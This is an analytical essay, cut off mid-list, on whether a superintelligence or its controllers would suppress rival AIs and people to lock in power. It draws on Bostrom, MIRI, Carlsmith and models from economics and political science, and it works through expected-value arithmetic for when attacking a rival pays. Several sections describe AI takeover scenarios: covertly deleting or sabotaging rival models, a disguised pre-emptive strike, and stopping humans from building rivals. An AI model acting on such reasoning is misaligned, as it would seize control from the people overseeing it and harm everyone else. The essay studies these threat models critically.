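# Would powerful AI keep itself or its owners in power by suppressing rivals?

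## What exactly is the claim?

Some people have long argued that once somebody builds a superintelligence, it or the people in charge of it would stop everyone else from catching up and so stay in power for a very long time, perhaps for good. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that is far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but the belief still shapes decisions. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on how many powerful AIs the future will contain, much of the talk of an "AI race" between countries and part of the original case for investing in AI companies rest on the assumption that the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board) can lock in its lead forever.

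Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who drafted a paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, give the idea in its plainest form. If a power-seeking AI gains enough power to exert substantial control over the future, we should expect it to keep other AI systems from gaining as much. They call this a natural first thought, and complain that it is short on clarity. Fuller versions of the argument add a claim about history, and then it looks like this:

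1. Dominant powers persist through active maintenance, meaning that they last because they keep working to prevent or defeat challenges.
2. A superintelligence, or whoever controls one, could become the dominant power in the world.
3. That power would have reason to suppress rival powers, meaning any AI system, state, firm or movement able, now or later, to displace it.
4. It would be able to suppress them.
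5. So its order would last.

The argument depends less on its historical premise than the premise's place at the top suggests. A superintelligence with the motive and the means to hold everyone down would stay in power even if every past empire had survived on habit alone. The historical premise is a reason to expect suppression in particular, rather than self-sustaining persistence, where an arrangement needs no guarding because nobody gains by changing course alone. *What is lock-in*, an essay from the group Formation Research, gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a technology that persists without being the best. A commenter disputes that QWERTY is worse than the alternatives, but either way nobody has to force typists to use it. If political power mostly lasts in the same way, a superintelligent order might also last without suppressing anyone.

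An AI could also have reason to suppress rivals and still not do it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model explicitly assumes that the leading AI attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides cannot avoid a fight by bargaining. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, doubts that an AI would automatically have the motive, since one that weighs several objectives at once may rate another course above world control. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further and argues that even an AI with goals its makers never intended would more likely cooperate with humans or keep out of their way than subjugate them. That argument concerns how an AI would treat humans, not rival AIs, so it bears only partly on the premise about motive.

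### AI as instrument, AI as ruler

Two quite different claims share these premises. In one, AI is the instrument of people who hold power: a government, a firm, a faction inside either. In the other, the AI is itself the dominant power and answers to nobody. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) keeps them apart by listing "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger from AI takeover. Formation Research draws a similar line between AI-enabled and AI-led lock-in, and adds a human-only kind, for which it cites the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini. (These are odd examples of permanence. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years.)

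In one form of the instrument version, the rival power is a government's own population. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how governments rely on police, intelligence services and soldiers to stay in power, and how that reliance restrains them. If rulers antagonise these forces too much, the forces can overthrow them or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse orders. AI that automates surveillance and fighting weakens both restraints, and might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it creates any pressure.

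One version of the claim is about rivalry between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" for an AI-derived advantage that would upset the nuclear balance and subject other states to one state's will. A newer version is about firms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally but do not release, suggests that a company, or a small group within it, could use such systems to accumulate power without outsiders noticing, because gains from better software don't require a visible build-up of hardware.

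In all of these the motive is human, so the claim doesn't depend on a theory of machine psychology. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the temptation in Cold War terms: a country that has a decisive weapon, and knows its adversary will have the same weapon next year, must either use its lead or lose it. It is more doubtful that people could control the AI. *The perpetual technological cage*, a short post, predicts that the first countries to develop superintelligence will make sure others cannot follow. One reader replied by asking why a superintelligence would take orders from humans at all, or care about their political divisions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same worry to argue against the race to build such systems. A system strong enough to beat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The version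 of the claim in which owners use AI to stay in power can therefore turn into the version in which the AI keeps itself in power.

If the AI itself rules, the claim doesn't depend on anyone controlling it, but the AI's motive is harder to establish. The argument has to rest on the structure of its goals, since nobody can point to ambition or fear of losing office. *The Second Superintelligence* argues that another superintelligent agent with different goals is a potential future threat to the AI's own goals. This gives two AIs with the same goals no reason to suppress each other.

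Both versions of the claim need a reason why power, once gained, would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, but that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. That also requires an explanation of why the available means of correction would fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether the country that wins a race would stay stable internally, even if it subdued everyone abroad.

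### Which status quo?

The common summary of the argument, that AI would entrench the status quo, means different things in the two versions. A government that automates its police is defending today's order, whereas an AI that takes power has to overturn that order before it has one of its own to preserve. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, describes this second sequence, in which a more capable newcomer arrives and then locks in a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo.

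Human rulers can go through the same two stages. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, regimes entrench themselves after a period of enormous change, partly because permanent loyalty is much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. A state that won a race to superintelligence would end the present balance among countries even if it left its own constitution alone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it probably wouldn't, since the controllers of such a system would gain unprecedented power at home as well. A firm could outcompete every human-staffed business in almost any sector it chose to enter while keeping property law intact, so whether it preserved the status quo depends on whether the term means the legal order or the economic one.

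The ambiguity weakens the argument if it is overlooked. Evidence that incumbents hold on to power by suppressing challengers bears on what an AI would do after it had gained power. Before that, the AI is the challenger, and the same evidence suggests that today's governments and firms will try to stop it. So the more reliably incumbents suppress challengers, the harder it is for a new power to displace them, unless it arrives too fast for anyone to react or the incumbents build it themselves and believe it is theirs.

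### What a singleton is, and what it need not do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can head off anything, inside or outside its borders, that might destroy or displace it, and it can settle the most important matters within them, such as taxation and the division of territory.

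Both are abilities, so a singleton need not crush every competitor. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a single superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because following it benefits people. In the world republic, parties could compete in elections and replace each other in office, but none could break up the republic or found a second one. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions and be nearly undetectable in daily life. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry also allows for diverse forms of organisation within strict limits, but adds that a singleton might obliterate the civilisation it took over.

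Even an AI that rules lightly could suppress rival AIs. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, one person imagined a singleton that lets human development continue as normal and only blocks existential catastrophes. Asked about a secret project to build a hostile AI, the commenter answered that the singleton would sabotage the project or contain the resulting system. Most people might never notice such a regime, but anyone building a dangerous competitor would see the project keep failing.

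In the singleton paper, Bostrom says only that an agency with a decisive technological lead "could" use it to prevent others from catching up, and that a singleton "might" be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he also describes a peaceful route, where support grows because only a singleton can end arms races and similar failures of coordination. He makes the stronger claim, that an AI with a large enough lead would use it to take control, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

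### Four more terms

That book also popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI that could disable every nuclear arsenal and every competing data centre before anyone could respond would have one. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines it more strictly as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

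The usual historical test case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats it as a chance to form a singleton that Washington declined to take, which would show that an actor able to suppress its rivals may choose not to. The case is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because nobody can settle whether the United States had that ability. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader thought that a few bombs, quickly replenished, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities.

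In a multipolar world, several comparably strong AI systems or AI-equipped powers coexist. This would happen, for example, if American and Chinese systems could seriously harm each other but neither could disable the other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few systems from a "fully diluted" world of countless ones. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside constraints keep AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but a singleton can still emerge later.

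Lock-in is a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of the world. For example, AI systems might enforce one constitution so reliably that nobody could amend it for a thousand years. Formation Research defines lock-in more loosely, as any feature of the world staying stable for a long time, and accepts that this includes the Great Wall of China. The argument's last line is a claim about lock-in, but lock-in doesn't imply that anyone suppressed rivals, because many things last without anyone suppressing the alternatives.

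Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to run a steelworks would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Takahashi gives a version of this thesis when he expects autonomous agents to gather resources that improve their predictions. The AI-as-ruler version of the claim relies largely on this thesis for its premise about motive.

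### Stopping a rival, or stopping anyone from building one

"Suppress" covers both defeating an existing rival and preventing one from emerging. Many of the scenarios describe the second. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the winner of the race uses threats or military force to halt all other AI programmes. *The perpetual technological cage* compares the leading countries to the first nuclear powers, which made treaties against proliferation.

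Preventing a rival superintelligence looks easier than defeating a finished one, because the targets are laboratories, chips and engineers rather than a superintelligence that can plan its own defence. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that a leading AI might break into competitors' computers and delete their models, or plant small bugs that quietly spoil the training. But the leader has to find a project before it can stop it, and Wu objects that it may not know about competitors who work in secret.

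Whether a leader would be preventing a rival or suppressing an existing one depends on timing, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model shows. They use "takeoff" for the period from when an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can mount an attack or a defence. Let TT be the length of takeoff, LT the second AGI's lag behind the first, and AT and DT the times an attack and a defence take. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, its attack lands at TT + AT and the second system's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT, so the first system wins if AT is less than LT + DT. Takeoff time cancels out of that condition, but it still determines whether the attack is prevention or suppression, because the second system comes into existence at LT.

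Suppose the rival appears 60 days after the first system, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three. If takeoff takes 30 days, the first system strikes on day 36, more than three weeks before its rival exists. If takeoff takes 90 days, it strikes on day 96 and still wins, because the rival's defence would not be ready until day 153. But by day 96 the rival is 36 days old and may have something to offer in exchange for being left alone. The model excludes this possibility by assumption.

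## Do dominant powers last because they suppress challengers?

Social scientists argued about the first premise, that dominant powers last through active maintenance, long before anyone applied it to AI. In the mid-twentieth century, many sociologists assumed instead that a society carries on as it is until something disturbs it, so only change needs an explanation. The American sociologist Barrington Moore (1966), in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, called this the "assumption of inertia" and suspected that his colleagues had borrowed it from physics.

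Moore replied that every generation has to create its customs and values anew, often painfully, and that particular people benefit from this work. To keep a value system going, he wrote, "human beings are punched, bullied, sent to jail, thrown into concentration camps, cajoled, bribed". One of his examples is the Chinese gentry of the nineteenth century, who judged business opportunities very differently from a modern American farmer. Moore thought that saying their culture looked down on commerce only describes the behaviour again. The gentry had grown up under rewards and penalties that discouraged the kinds of money-making that would have destroyed the authority of the dominant groups.

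This supports the premise less than it first appears to. Moore's list goes on to include making people into heroes, encouraging them to read newspapers and teaching them sociology. Such things take effort, and they may stop a challenge from ever arising, but they are a long way from defeating a rival. His own comparison of countries also contains an awkward case. On the route to capitalist democracy, landed upper classes that opposed the change were swept aside in revolution or civil war, whereas the English landed class joined in and was still running parliamentary government on the eve of the First World War. It lasted by making room for new wealth. (It was much less accommodating to the English peasantry, which the enclosure of common land destroyed.)

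The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue more generally, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), that staying dominant takes continuing effort. Institutions distribute resources unequally, so some people always have a reason to want different rules, and the rules last only while they have enough political support. Much of the conflict is over how rules are interpreted and enforced. Opponents who cannot repeal a rule may add new rules beside it or use it for a purpose its makers did not intend. A rule can also lose its effect through neglect, as a minimum wage does if prices rise and nobody updates it. On this account, a dominant group that does nothing to maintain its position can lose it even if no one defeats the group.

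### Elites that pay to keep control

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, modelled when such effort is worthwhile. The end of colonial rule in Latin America and the end of slavery in the American South changed who held formal power, but seem to have changed the economy much less. To explain this, they distinguish de jure power, which constitutions and electoral systems allocate, from de facto power, which a group gets from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise.

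In the model, many citizens work for a small elite of landowners. If employers compete for labour, workers earn everything they produce and landowners make no profit. If landowners can repress labour, they hold wages down, but repression may waste some output. Suppose ten landowners employ 1,000 workers, who could each produce 10 units. Repression wastes a tenth of the 10,000 units, and the workers get 60 per cent of the remaining 9,000. Each worker then earns 5.4 units instead of 10, and each landowner gets 360 instead of nothing.

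The two groups compete for control in every period, in the following order:

1. Each person decides how much to spend on de facto power for their own group, for example on lobbying, bribes or armed men.
2. Chance determines how well the citizens organise themselves. In some periods there is an uprising, and in others very little happens.
3. If the country is a democracy, the citizens get a fixed amount of extra power.
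4. The stronger group chooses how the labour market works now and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

The workers lose 4,600 from repression and the landowners gain only 3,600, yet the workers spend nothing, because each would be giving up money for a slightly better chance of getting back 4.6. Each landowner has 360 at stake. Acemoglu and Robinson show that in almost all cases only one group invests, and that this group is the elite as long as the citizens greatly outnumber it.

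Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit of money brings in just one unit of expected benefit. Suppose that outside democracy each of the ten reaches that point after spending 20, and that each unit of money buys one unit of power. The elite then has 200 units of power and wins whenever the citizens' organisation comes out at 200 or less. Democracy then gives the citizens an extra 50. The landowners' gain from winning and the price of influence haven't changed, so they raise their spending until their odds are back where they were. Each now spends 25, because 250 minus the citizens' extra 50 is 200. In general, each member of the elite spends an extra η/(φM), where η is the citizens' advantage in a democracy, φ is the power that one unit of money buys, and M is the number of people in the elite. Labour repression is therefore exactly as likely in a democracy as it was before.

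Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. It holds only if money buys influence equally well in both regimes, each further unit of influence costs the same, and democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power. If influence is harder to buy in a democracy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. But the premise requires only that elites work harder when somebody threatens their position, and they also do so in the version of the model with partial recovery.

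In the model, a patient landowning elite spends more and keeps control more often, because part of the return on its spending comes later. Giving citizens a larger advantage under democracy can backfire, since landowners then spend more to avoid it. But if the advantage is large enough, landowners may find that no amount they can afford would win, and stop trying. Democracy then lasts without further effort from anyone. The model therefore allows power to persist either through active maintenance or on its own. For some parameter values both are possible, and the outcome depends on what people expect.

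In a variant of the model, overthrowing democracy takes more power than influencing its economic rules. The elite can then get its preferred labour laws more often in a democracy than outside one, because it spends so much trying to end democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that this result depends on the mathematical form of their assumptions. An outside observer would see regular elections and unchanging wages, and could easily miss the conflict over both.

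A shorter paper, Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), applies the idea to the American South. The Civil War ended slavery, and freed slaves got the vote. After the last Northern troops left in 1877, the old political elite kept control. It blocked the distribution of land to former slaves and took away their vote with literacy tests and poll taxes, while the Ku Klux Klan used violence. Income per head in the South was about 70 per cent of the national level before the war and still only about half in the 1940s. This system collapsed after black workers had moved north, machines had begun to pick cotton, and the civil rights movement and the federal government had intervened. In the model's terms, machines reduced what landowners gained from cheap labour, and the political changes made their power harder to obtain.

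The story fits the model well, but it illustrates the model rather than testing it, because neither paper measures what Southern landowners spent on politics before and after the war. The shorter paper also describes a kind of persistence that could easily be mistaken for rulers suppressing their challengers. In Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe, power passed from one group to another while harmful policies went on, because each new group found the existing system as useful as the last one had. The position of power lasted in these countries even though the rulers who held it failed to hold off their challengers.

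### Will a monopolist outspend a newcomer?

Economists have looked for a similar asymmetry in competition between firms. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published a model in which a monopolist and a possible entrant compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever is willing to spend more on research gets it. Suppose the monopolist earns 100, but the two firms would earn 35 each if the entrant got the patent. The monopolist gains 65 by keeping the entrant out, while the entrant gains only 35 by getting in, so the monopolist can outbid it and still earn more than if it had let the entrant in.

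The difference arises because competition reduces total profit. Two firms earning 35 each make 70 between them, 30 less than the monopolist made alone, and only the monopolist takes that loss into account. If the firms could share the market without lowering prices, each would earn 50 and both would have equally strong reasons to win the patent. The monopolist doesn't have to use the technology it has paid for, because the patent is valuable to it for keeping a rival out.

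Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on patents not being transferable. In the example above, if the entrant wins the patent and sells it to the monopolist, the two firms together make 30 more than if they competed. If they split that 30 equally, each ends up with 50. Winning the patent is then worth 50 to each firm, so the monopolist no longer has a stronger incentive to win it. The monopoly survives even if the entrant wins, because the entrant sells the patent to the monopolist.

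The economist Jennifer Reinganum raised a more serious problem in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, research succeeds at an unpredictable time, so spending more doesn't guarantee the patent as it does in Gilbert and Newbery's. In equilibrium, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less often than not. For example, an invention might make the old technology worthless and earn its owner 120. Until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps collecting its 100 and the challenger collects nothing, so success would raise the incumbent's income by 20 and the challenger's by 120. The incumbent does worry about losing the race, but it has less reason to hurry because its own success would also end the income it already has. Kenneth Arrow had described this replacement effect in 1962.

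The incentive to pre-empt therefore depends on the size of the innovation. According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), a paper that summarises this debate, the incentive is strongest when the innovation is "non-drastic", meaning that the old technology can still compete with the new one. The example with 100 and 35 fits this description, since the old monopolist stays in business after entry.

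Pre-emption also depends on exclusive rights. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey written long after the original model, says that a head start lets a firm pre-empt its rivals only if it gives the firm a distinct advantage in securing an exclusive right to the innovation. He adds that patents give rather little protection in many industries. If the entrant in the example could enter the market with either of two independent technologies, the monopolist would have to outbid it for both. That would cost about 70 to protect a gain of 65, so a monopolist that foresaw this would let the entrant in.

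Leads matter more in some kinds of race than in others. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) contrasts two kinds of model. In the first, past research has no effect on a firm's present chances, so nobody can pull ahead and everyone competes hard until the discovery. In the second, progress is certain and even a tiny lead is decisive, so the follower gives up and the leader can behave almost like an unchallenged monopolist. In *Innovation by Leaders*, the economist Federico Etro later reversed Reinganum's conclusion for markets with free entry where the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance, finding that the leader invests more than any outsider. But this leader stays ahead by inventing better things, which is hardly suppression. Etro also argues that lasting monopoly can be a sign of a competitive market, and that something must be blocking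 entry where leaders are constantly replaced.

### Persistence that nobody enforces

The simplest way for dominance to sustain itself is through what economists call increasing returns. In Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies, new users arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer technology A and others prefer B, but everyone also benefits from choosing what others already use. Suppose a person's own preference is worth 10 and each existing user adds 1. Once A is more than ten users ahead, every new user chooses A, even those who prefer B. The chance order of early arrivals therefore decides which technology wins, without anyone having to suppress the other.

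The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to this kind of momentum. Political institutions take a lot of money and effort to set up, and once they exist people learn how they work and make plans that depend on them. A pension system that millions of people have paid into is hard to abolish even if no government would design it the same way today. But Pierson also counts power as a source of momentum, because a group that gains authority can change the rules in its own favour and weaken its opponents, which makes its next victory easier. Part of the momentum he describes therefore comes from suppressing opponents.

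Coordination can also hold an arrangement in place. In a review of research on political institutions, Thelen notes a growing number of studies that explain why institutions persist when they help employers and other groups coordinate. An employer may dislike the national system of wage bargaining and still see no point in being the only one to leave. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that mechanisms like Arthur's explain why particular arrangements last, but argue that they don't explain how an economy can stay the same while its political institutions keep changing. The objection is fair in the Southern case, where the formal rules changed completely and people had every chance to settle on something new.

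Legitimacy is harder to classify. People often obey a government because they think it has a right to rule, and the government then needs less force. Moore would answer that somebody had to spend resources teaching them this. But parents also pass beliefs to their children without help from the state, and a belief that a ruler once spent resources to spread can last after the spending stops.

People can also support a ruler they don't believe in because they fear what would come next. *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, describes institutions that survive because people expect a first reform to lead to further changes they would like less. A merchant who would welcome a parliament for property owners may support an absolute king, without being threatened, if he thinks such a parliament would soon give everyone the vote. The paper also suggests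 that institutions may stand still less often than economists and political scientists tend to suppose. If so, some of the persistence that both sides want to explain may not exist.

### What happens when enforcement lapses

The best way to tell the two kinds of persistence apart is to see what happens when enforcement stops. If a country's traffic police all stayed home for a month, many drivers would speed, but hardly any would switch to the other side of the road. The two rules look equally stable while the police are on duty. The speed limit depends on active maintenance because individual drivers gain by breaking it, while the rule about which side to drive on sustains itself.

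Some political orders have collapsed when enforcement lapsed. When federal troops left the American South in 1877, the political rights that Washington had been protecting did not survive, so the Reconstruction order had depended on enforcement. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months in 1989 once it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. The collapse of Jim Crow points the same way, but less clearly, because cotton-picking machines and migration had weakened it before the federal government stepped in.

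Such cases are hard to interpret because governments seldom stop enforcing at random. They often stop because they are already losing, or because they believe nobody will notice. A short lapse may also show very little if people expect the police back next week. Effective suppression can be almost invisible too, since a challenger who is sure to lose doesn't try. A follower who drops out of a patent race, for example, leaves no record of a fight, so counting only arrests and battles would miss this kind of suppression.

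Another test is whether elites spend more on lobbying, bribery or private force soon after losing formal power. They should if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, but they have no particular reason to if the arrangement sustains itself. This test doesn't require enforcement to stop, but much of the relevant spending is secret or illegal, which makes it hard to measure.

People most often argue for the premise by citing rulers who lasted a long time and jailed or killed their opponents. This is much weaker evidence than either test would provide, because many rulers who fell quickly did the same. To show that suppression made the difference, we would have to compare similar powers that differed in how much they suppressed their challengers. The example of the English landed class suggests that the powers that gave way might turn out to have lasted longer.

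### How much of the premise survives

Not all dominant powers last because they suppress challengers. Some arrangements last because people gain by acting alike, and others because people fear the alternatives. It is much more plausible that when an order gives a few people large benefits at the expense of others who could gain by changing it, those few usually have to keep working to preserve it, often by suppressing challengers. Many of the political orders people have in mind when they talk about dominant powers fit this description. This doesn't mean that suppression works, or that the powerful will always outspend their challengers.

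Even the narrower version rests on facts about humans that may not hold for AI. Moore's argument depends on each new generation having to learn its loyalties from scratch. An AI that could reliably copy its goals into its successors would avoid most of that work, so holding its own side together might take very little effort, however much it had to do about outsiders. An AI also might not need many other people to carry out its orders, as human rulers do.

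In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has the advantage because it is small and the citizens are too numerous to organise. A single AI would be an elite of one, with no other members to rely on, and the model implies that it would invest more in keeping control than a larger elite would. If it cared about the distant future, it would also resemble the model's patient elite, which invests heavily. But its challengers might be a handful of other AI systems, or thousands of copies of one system acting together, and these would not have the citizens' difficulty in organising. Acemoglu and Robinson note that if the citizens did not outnumber the elite, the citizens might be the ones who invest.

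The patent models leave out force and assume a state that enforces exclusive rights. A power that dominated the world would have no state above it. It would have to block every route to a rival system by itself, although it could destroy a laboratory as well as outbid one. In Gilbert and Newbery's example, the monopolist has more to lose from entry than the entrant has to gain, because both firms survive and compete away part of the profit. If a rival AI would instead replace the leader completely and take everything it had, the leader would have 100 to lose and the rival 100 to gain, so the leader would no longer have the stronger incentive to fight.

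## Why would a superintelligence want to suppress rival intelligences?

If an AI holds power for itself, its motive for suppressing rivals must come from its own goals. A 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was an early attempt to derive such motives. He argued that almost any goal-seeking system will try to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers take care to prevent this. For example, he argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

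A rival of similar ability threatens all of this. Suppose one AI wants a desert for solar panels to power its search for proofs, and another wants the same desert for a steelworks. The second AI could take the land, undo the first's work or switch it off, even if neither dislikes the other. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), from a research institute that opposes building superintelligence with anything like current methods, compares humans who get in an AI's way to a wall in front of a ball that the AI is trying to move uphill. A rival superintelligence would be a much worse obstacle than a wall because it could predict what the AI would try next.

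But an AI that would be better off without a rival won't necessarily attack it. In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that if something would help many agents reach their goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad objects to this inference in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

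One participant in an early online discussion of AI safety made the argument more bluntly. He wrote that any AI, friendly or not, that lets another arise will constantly have to fight for its life and its goals and will eventually lose, so the obvious stable solution is to become a singleton. When somebody asked about an AI that wants the universe to contain as many distinct intelligences as possible, he replied that it would probably do better to destroy any other AIs that came along and fill the universe with slightly different low-level minds. When questioned further, he accepted that an AI's behaviour would depend on its exact values and that becoming a singleton might take a lot of resources.

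### When suppression pays

Suppose that an AI already dominates the world, and that staying in control is worth 100 to it and losing control is worth 0. A weaker rival then appears, with a 5 per cent chance of one day displacing the leader if left alone. Tolerating the rival is therefore worth 95 to the leader. If the leader can eliminate the rival with certainty and negligible losses, doing so is worth almost 100, so the leader is better off suppressing it.

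Now suppose the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that failure means defeat for the leader. Attacking is then worth 90, so the leader does better to leave the rival alone, even though the leader is much stronger and would probably win.

In general, let r be the chance that a tolerated rival displaces the leader, f the chance that an attack ends in the leader's defeat, and c the share of control's value that attacking uses up. Attacking is worth 1 − f − c and tolerating is worth 1 − r, so suppression is the better choice when f + c is less than r. A bigger lead lowers f by making an attack safer, but it also lowers r by making the rival less dangerous, so the motive does not necessarily grow with the leader's power. An AI that nobody could ever displace would be no safer for attacking, although it may still want what the rival has. If the rival in the example also uses a tenth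 of the resources that the leader wants, tolerating it is worth only 95 per cent of 90, or 85.5, and the risky attack becomes the better choice.

Whether an AI would attack a rival also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of displacing the leader every year, the total risk is just under 10 per cent after two years, about 14 per cent after three and about 40 per cent after ten. If attacking now carries a 10 per cent risk, an AI that cares only about the next two years would leave the rival alone, but one that cares about the next three would attack. If the yearly risk never falls, the forum participant is right that the leader eventually loses. But if the leader grows fast enough to halve the risk each year, its chance of ever being displaced stays just below 10 per cent, so it has no need to attack.

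### People who could build another one

A leading AI that defeats one rival may soon face another. Suppose people build ten rivals in turn, each with a 5 per cent chance of displacing the leading AI if tolerated. If it tolerates all ten, it has about a 60 per cent chance of staying in control. If it attacks each one, with a 10 per cent risk of losing control each time, its chance falls to about 35 per cent. If it instead carries out a single operation that stops people from building any rivals, also with a 10 per cent risk, its chance is 90 per cent. An AI that would tolerate any single rival could therefore have good reason to stop people from building them.

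Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, are the best-known defenders of the view that a superintelligence would get rid of humans. Their institute's *The Problem* argues that one reason is that humans, however weak in a fight, could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. MIRI expects that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals for good would probably take it.

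The argument gives the AI a reason to take away people's ability to build rivals, but that falls short of a reason to kill them. An AI that controlled every chip factory and large data centre would already have removed most of the threat. MIRI's separate reasons for expecting extinction are that a superintelligence could use the matter and energy that humans live on, or that its machinery could make the planet too hot for life. Those deaths would result from indifference, so they would not be evidence that the AI suppresses rivals.

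Yudkowsky and Soares describe the motive more broadly in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours, including alien civilisations, or prevent any from coming into existence. In their account, the AI would do this mainly to get the resources in its neighbours' part of the universe.

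An EA Forum essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody takes the reasoning furthest. It argues that an AI would first destroy other AIs in a silent strike that humans would mistake for a technical failure, and would then attack humans because they could build new rivals. The essay calls a pre-emptive strike the most rational strategy. But it assumes that the AI waits until it is certain of success, and almost any plan looks good if it cannot fail.

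### Gambles that a government would refuse

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take control of the world, and argued that these reasons would restrain an AI less. Wu quotes his list of reasons: bounded utility functions, decision rules that do not maximise, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems.

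A bounded utility function has a ceiling, so beyond some point further gains add very little. Suppose a state controls half the world's resources and could gamble them all on a 60 per cent chance of controlling everything. If half already gives it 90 per cent of the most utility it could get, it refuses, because the gamble is worth only 60 per cent on average. An AI that values every unit of resources equally takes the gamble, because keeping half is worth only 50 per cent to it.

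The other items on the list also have human examples. A cabinet may rule out a first strike because it thinks first strikes are wrong, without working out the odds. Leaders may not know that their advantage is decisive, as the argument over the American atomic monopoly suggests. And a coup plotter has to recruit officers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan.

Wu agrees that these things would restrain an AI less, arguing that they come from emotions and subjective values, which AI systems would lack at first. This seems wrong for at least two of them. A ceiling on utility is a mathematical property that an AI's goals could have as easily as a person's, and a rule against first strikes doesn't require feelings. Thorstad lists bounded utilities, risk aversion and moral constraints among the things designers might try to build in. Bostrom's point is more convincing about coordination,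 since copies of one AI might work together without having to be persuaded. But that depends on the copies keeping the same goals after doing different work for some time.

Wu argues against the motive to suppress rivals by raising the case of an AI with several objectives. Such an AI might, for example, value a rival's scientific discoveries more than the extra safety it would get by destroying the rival.

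### How much depends on an easy win

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out the conditions under which an AI would choose to seek power. It is mainly about AI systems taking over the world, but Carlsmith says the framework also covers lesser kinds of power-seeking, so we can apply it to an AI deciding whether to suppress a rival.

Incentives to suppress a rival matter only if the AI can plan and acts on its plans. It has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and attacking the rival has to be among the plans it considers. It also has to care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for the attack to succeed and be useful. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from an attack that takes a month.

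If the AI meets these conditions, five factors determine whether it attacks. With the numbers from the earlier example, they are:

- **Non-takeover satisfaction**, or how much it values the best plan that leaves the rival alone (95).
- **Ambition**, or how much it values the world it would have after succeeding (100).
- **Inhibition**, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (nothing so far).
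- **Success probability** (90 per cent).
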